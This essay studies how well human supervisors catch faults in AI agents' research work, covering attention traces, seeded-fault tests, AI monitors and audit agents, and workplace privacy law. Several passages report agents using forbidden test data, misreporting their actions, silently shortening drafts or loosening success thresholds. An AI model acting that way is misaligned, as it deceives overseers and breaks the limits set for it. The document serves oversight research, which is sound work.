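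One developer on a large shared system was an exception, reading and approving every line. Twelve of the 17 worked for the same company, and most gave their agents small, quick tasks that hardly needed watching. Research runs that last for days may call for different habits.

In *The Work Behind Delegation*, Park, Arvi and colleagues (2026) observed 19 developers and analysed 102 Reddit discussions. They distinguish monitoring, in which the developer follows what the agent is doing, from waiting, in which the developer leaves it running and does something else. Some developers alternated between the two, and some had other agents do part of the supervising. A long gap in a supervisor's attention trace may therefore be a deliberate wait. The gap matters only if a critical item needed a response before the supervisor came back.

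In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026), 12 people used a web-browsing agent for several tasks, including working out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts at this task gave the wrong answer. In six, the agent had failed to find the youth price and estimated it, and only three of those six people noticed. In a different task, according to the log, the agent had put three items in an online shopping basket. The participant read and believed this, but the basket contained two. An attention trace would have shown that this person had read the relevant line, but not that the line was false.

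In a second experiment, participants judged whether an agent's answers were correct. Some left screenshots unopened, and several missed information but believed they had checked thoroughly. Those who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process had seemed reasonable.

### Naming the items and recording exposure

The test starts from a decision the supervisor must make, such as whether to accept a claim that a new training method beats the old one. Someone other than the supervisor lists the information that could change that decision, where it appears and how soon the supervisor needs it. They should fix the list before the session. Afterwards, it is tempting to call something critical only because the supervisor missed it.

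Earlier failures are a good source of items. *DiscoveryAgent* (Queen, Ciucă and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which agents run analyses and a scientist can choose the hypotheses. In one run, the system downloaded test data that the researchers had told it to avoid, which would have made its model look better than it was. In a genetics project, it sorted genes into families by the first letters of their names, which made no biological sense. A list for the next project could include where the data came from and how the agent defined its categories. For an omission, such as edits without tests, the list should name where the supervisor could confirm that something is missing.

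Next, the software should record exposure, meaning when the relevant lines were on screen, since an access log shows only that someone opened the file. Exposure should require a minimum time on screen. A 30-word warning takes about 7.5 seconds to read, so two seconds during a fast scroll should not count. The supervisor may also learn about an item from a colleague or an AI assistant, and the software should record that too where possible.

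The third step is to compare the version the supervisor last saw with the current one, which is the idea behind awareness deviation. Developers in Dhanorkar and colleagues' study felt they had to review everything again after each correction, because the agent might have altered something else. Software could narrow down what they need to review. DiscoveryAgent saves its code as it works and labels each version with the step that produced it, so a researcher can recover a file as it stood at a particular time, such as 10:15. The comparison should cover only the critical item, not the whole file, or correcting a spelling mistake would make the file count as unseen.

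The evaluator can then ask short questions to help determine whether the supervisor took in what was on the screen, such as "How many of the 40 runs finished?" or "Which data did the agent use to choose the best model?" The evaluator should ask them only after the supervisor has made the decision, so that they do not reveal the fault. Some questions should be about items with nothing wrong, so that being asked about an item is not a clue. As with the pilots, a follow-up question can show whether the supervisor understood what the fact implied.

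### Seeding the faults

To test whether a supervisor would notice a problem unprompted, the evaluator has to plant one, because a question can test only whether the supervisor knows a fact.

Queen and colleagues ran the closest existing experiment. They inserted 36 errors into a paper written by AI agents and gave eight machine-learning researchers an hour to review it. All eight had the paper and the code. Four also had the agents' saved records and an "audit agent", an AI assistant that could search those records and answer questions.

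| | Paper and code | With audit agent and records |
|---|---|---|
| Problems reported per person | 5.25 | 8.25 |
| Seeded errors found per person | 0.25 | 3.50 |
| Share of the 36 errors found | 0.7% | 9.7% |

The audit agent probably helped a great deal, but the groups were tiny, and the first group was not allowed any AI tools. Even the better group missed nine errors in ten. The experiment scored only what people reported, so it cannot show whether they missed errors because they never reached the relevant passage or read it without noticing anything wrong. Also recording which passages they viewed would have distinguished the two.

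The reviewers reported 54 problems, 39 of which matched no seeded error. Some may have been false alarms and others real mistakes by the agents. An evaluator has to check them, or the test will penalise people for finding real faults that nobody planted. The test also needs unaltered material, because otherwise someone who reports every item as suspicious would get a perfect score.

Good seeded faults are hard to make. Queen and colleagues generated 75 candidates with a language model, then removed duplicates, easy faults and those that were almost impossible to find in an hour. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026) describes planting 100 errors in ten psychology papers to test AI reviewers. The first attempt failed, and making good errors required deleting text as well as altering it. In one paper, the deleted sentence explained how the researchers had calculated their main measure.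 Deletions are especially relevant to AI-run research, where the problem may be that the agent skipped a check.

The evaluator should also confirm that each planted fault has the intended effect, because a supervisor may be right to ignore a bug that makes no difference to the results. In *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (2026), the person running the project applied a similar check to the automated tests. They said, "I don't trust a test just because it passes," and deliberately recreated failures to see whether the tests caught them.

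Pistillo and colleagues note that US airport security projects images of fictitious weapons onto screeners' live X-ray feeds, and that clinical laboratories must process samples whose results the regulator already knows. They propose similar tests for AI companies, using flaws such as a code change with a hidden backdoor, and report that nobody has published one for the people who review what AI monitors flag. The fictitious weapon disappears when the screener responds, but a fault planted in a research project can spread into later experiments, so it is safer to plant faults in a copy of the project. If the test has to use live work, someone must keep a list of the faults and remove them before anyone relies on the results.

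### An invented example with 40 runs

In a hypothetical example, an agent trains 40 models overnight, half with a new method and half with the old one, and reports that the new method is better. An evaluator has planted a fault in each of ten critical items. The supervisor has an hour to decide whether to accept the claim.

| Seeded fault | Opened the item? | Noticed the fault? |
|---|---|---|
| The average leaves out three failed runs | Yes | Yes |
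| Two runs used the same random seed | Yes | Yes |
| The summary gives the best score as the average | Yes | Yes |
| The agent edited the code without rerunning the tests | Yes | Yes |
| The new method got twice as many tuning attempts | Yes | No |
| Some test questions appear in the training data | Yes | No |
| The evaluation script changed after run 25 | Yes | No |
| The agent lowered the score needed to count as a success | Yes | No |
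| One run restarted from the wrong saved model | No | No |
| A warning reports that the software skipped some examples | No | No |

The supervisor opened eight of the ten items, so coverage was 80%. They noticed four of the eight faults in those items, so detection after exposure was 50%. Multiplying the two gives the share of all faults they caught, 0.8 × 0.5 = 40%.

The 40% total alone doesn't show whether a supervisor left items unopened or missed faults in the items they opened. A second supervisor might open only four items and notice the fault in every one, which gives 40% coverage, 100% detection and the same 40% total. If the first supervisor opened all ten items and still noticed half the faults, they would catch only one more. The second could catch up to six more by opening the rest. Reporting only coverage would make the first supervisor look twice as good as the second, and reporting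 only detection would do the reverse.

Supervisors' detection rates are comparable only if the items they opened were equally hard. The second supervisor may have opened the four with the most obvious faults. If several people review the same faults, the evaluator can estimate how hard each one is to detect.

The version record can also change the diagnosis. Suppose the first supervisor opened the evaluation script and the success threshold before the agent changed them, and never went back. They would then have seen the faulty versions of only six items. Coverage falls to 60%, and detection rises to four out of six, or 67%. The total is still 40%, but two apparent failures of perception happened because the supervisor didn't look again. A marker showing what has changed since the supervisor's last visit might prevent such misses.

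The questions help with the remaining two. If the supervisor can say that the new method got 20 tuning attempts and the old one got 10, they registered the numbers but did not realise the comparison was unfair. Marking the numbers in red might help, but teaching the supervisor why tuning matters would probably help more.

### When nobody knows what is critical

A pilot's critical items are known from decades of accidents and a good understanding of the aircraft. Research is supposed to produce surprises, so the most important fault may be one that nobody thought to list. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that this problem may be worse with AI, because developers train models partly on human approval, which rewards work that looks correct to human judges. The errors that remain are likely to be the ones people find hardest to spot. If so, a supervisor could do well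 on seeded faults and still miss most of the real ones, because the people who invent the faults have the same blind spots.

A standard way to estimate how many faults reviewers have missed is to compare what two people find when they work independently. If one finds six real faults and the other finds five, with three in common, the estimated total is 6 × 5 / 3, or ten. Together they have found eight, so about two remain. The method assumes that the faults one reviewer finds are no more likely than the rest to be found by the other. If both reviewers tend to miss the same kinds of fault, the estimate is too low, so the method is better at showing that faults remain than at showing that none do.

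When a real error is discovered, evaluators can also check the attention trace to see whether the supervisor had the evidence on screen before making the decision. This method uses real faults instead of invented ones, but a line that clearly points to the error in hindsight may have looked ordinary among thousands of others.

### When something else does the reading

The second difficulty is that a good supervisor may hardly read the log, and may instead ask another model to read it or rely on automated checks. A test that counted only what appeared on their screen would put their coverage near zero.

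Whether it is negligent to skip reading the code depends on how good the substitute is. *Diffs Are Cheap, Show Me the Trajectory* (Luo, Gao et al., 2026) tested AI agents as reviewers of code written by other agents. Given only the code, the reviewers raised 23% of the concerns on a reference list. Given the full log as well, they raised 26%, and the best way of organising the log increased this to 30%. A model wrote the list by comparing each program with a known solution, so some of the concerns may be minor, but these reviewers would still be a poor replacement for reading the code.

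Programs that apply fixed rules can be much more reliable within their limits. In *From Prose to Properties* (2026), a rule-based checker caught all 553 faults that researchers had planted in the recorded evidence for research claims. Two AI judges with the same evidence caught 342 and 319. All the faults were in material from two papers, and the checker could test only what someone had specified. *Separating Decision Time from Decision Quality in the Real-Time Gap* (2026) describes a project in which agents did much of the research but their output had to pass fixed checks. Researchers registered each experiment in advance, tested each analysis script on cases with known answers, and used a program to compare every reported number with the original files. The checks caught two errors, including a draft that an agent had shortened without saying so.

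When a supervisor relies on checks instead of reading the work, the critical items become what the checks cover, whether they ran and what they flagged. In the software case study, existing checks covered 69 of 84 security concerns from outside lists, which left 15 for someone to examine in another way.

Evaluators can still use seeded faults in this arrangement if they plant them before the automated stage and record the last stage each one reaches. Suppose a monitor flags 80% of the faults, and the supervisor opens half of those flags and notices half of the faults they open. The supervisor catches 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 20%, of the seeded faults. Even a supervisor who noticed every fault they opened would catch only 40%, because the other 60% are never opened.

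Supervisors also need to check an audit agent's answers. In Queen and colleagues' experiment, one agent reported a numerical error in the paper, then withdrew the claim when the reviewer pointed to a figure that contradicted it. A supervisor who accepted the first answer would have reported an error that did not exist.

### When the evidence does not exist yet

In research, the decisive evidence may not exist until someone runs another experiment, whereas a dial's value is visible to anyone who looks. Most of the defects that Dissanayake and colleagues' participants failed to fix went undetected because nobody ran a test that would have exposed them.

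Luo and colleagues give an example in which an agent added a feature to a program that converts data from one form to another. The agent wrote in its log that the feature would respect any conversion rules users had set up. An AI reviewer tested this claim by setting up a rule that should always produce the number 999, but the program returned 1. The reviewer knew what to test from reading the log, but even the closest reading of that sentence would not have revealed the defect.

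DiscoveryAgent reported that a group of genes linked to immune disease was unusually rich in possible drug targets. When the researchers repeated the analysis and adjusted for how much scientists know about each gene, only the link with small-molecule drugs remained. No one could have seen this in the original log, because the system had never made the adjustment.

For faults of this kind, the item on the list should be an action, such as rerunning the comparison with equal tuning. The evaluator then records whether the supervisor asked for it, got the result and understood it. Time spent looking is a poor substitute for this record, because a supervisor who spends two minutes on the log and then orders the right experiment has done better than one who reads for an hour and approves the claim.

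### What people do once they know the score

People who know that software is measuring their attention can learn to do only what it requires. In 2024, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which American insurers fund, published a study of 14 people who drove a Tesla with its Autopilot system for a month. The car reminded them to keep their hands on the wheel. As the drivers learned how the reminders worked, they did more non-driving activities around the time of each reminder. They responded quickly enough to stop it from escalating, then took their hands off the wheel again sooner than they had at first.

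An office version would be even easier to satisfy. A supervisor who knows that coverage counts can open every file and scroll to the end, or write a script to do it. Suppose the supervisor in the example opens all ten items but rushes and notices only three of the faults. Coverage rises from 80% to 100%, so a manager who looked only at coverage would conclude that oversight had improved, even though the share of faults caught fell from 40% to 30%.

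Tests with seeded faults are harder to game, because the supervisor has to find the faults. But supervisors can learn what seeded faults look like, warn colleagues, or spend their time hunting for them instead of thinking about the research. Seeding also makes faults more common than usual, and so easier to find. Pistillo and colleagues expect such tests to overstate real detection, because reviewers behave differently when they suspect a test.

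The organisation can avoid some of this by telling everyone that it seeds faults, without announcing when. It can also keep the faults rare, vary their type and retire any that people have discussed. Keeping the programme secret might give more natural results, but supervisors who discovered it could reasonably stop trusting their employer and the material they work with.

### Privacy and workplace law

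An attention trace can also show when someone takes breaks, which colleagues' work they look up and how long they struggle with a page. Elfares and colleagues warn that eye tracking can reveal a person's intentions and emotional state as well, and recommend that tools process the data on the user's own computer and ask for explicit consent.

Consent gives employees weak protection from monitoring because they may fear the consequences of refusing. For this reason, European data protection law generally does not treat consent requested by an employer as freely given. Employers usually have to show that the monitoring is necessary and proportionate, and tell staff about it. In December 2024, the French regulator CNIL fined a property company €40,000 over software that took screenshots and counted periods of 3 to 15 minutes without keyboard or mouse activity as time not worked. CNIL objected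 that staff could have been in a meeting or on the phone during those periods.

The European Union's AI Act bans AI systems that infer employees' emotions from biometric data, except for medical or safety reasons, and classifies systems that monitor and evaluate workers' performance as high-risk. A tool that estimated stress from a supervisor's pupils could fall under the ban, while one that recorded which version of a file was on screen probably would not. American law is more permissive and varies by state. New York requires private employers to give staff written notice of electronic monitoring. Illinois requires written consent before a company collects scans of a person's iris or face geometry, a rule that could cover some webcam eye trackers.

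The test needs much less data than most monitoring software collects. It can run in scheduled sessions, record only the critical items and discard the raw trace after scoring. For many purposes, the employer needs only team totals.

### Improving the tools or judging the person

The results are most useful for improving what supervisors read. In a third experiment, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tested an interface that listed a task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster with it, but their final judgements were not meaningfully more accurate. When they missed an error, they were also more confident that the agent was right. The interface would therefore have looked like a success if only speed or confidence had been measured.

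The results are also useful for training, because supervisors can review the items they missed and learn why. This works best if only the supervisor and the trainer see the results. People who expect the results to affect their pay have a reason to hide confusion, which is what the trainer most needs to see.

Judging individuals requires far more data. In the example, the supervisor noticed four of eight faults, so the 95% confidence interval for their noticing rate runs from about 16% to 84%. To reliably tell a person who notices 50% of the faults they open from one who notices 70%, an employer would need about 93 opened faults from each, or about a dozen such sessions per person. A team of 20 would produce 160 opened faults in one session, enough to estimate the team's average to within about eight percentage points if the results are independent.

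A low score may also reflect the system's design more than the supervisor's ability. If every supervisor misses the same warning on page 300 of a log, replacing one of them will not help. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that current agent systems weaken the abilities that oversight depends on. They describe "approval fatigue", in which people get so many permission requests that they stop reading them. Their proposals include designing interfaces that help people regain situation awareness and rotating staff before their attention fails.

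Some jobs, such as approving the release of a powerful model, may still justify individual testing. The fairest test would be an announced examination that includes enough faults to give a reliable score, lets people use their normal tools and allows them to challenge the marking. Attention traces from daily work would be a poor substitute because they would mostly reflect which projects each person supervised.
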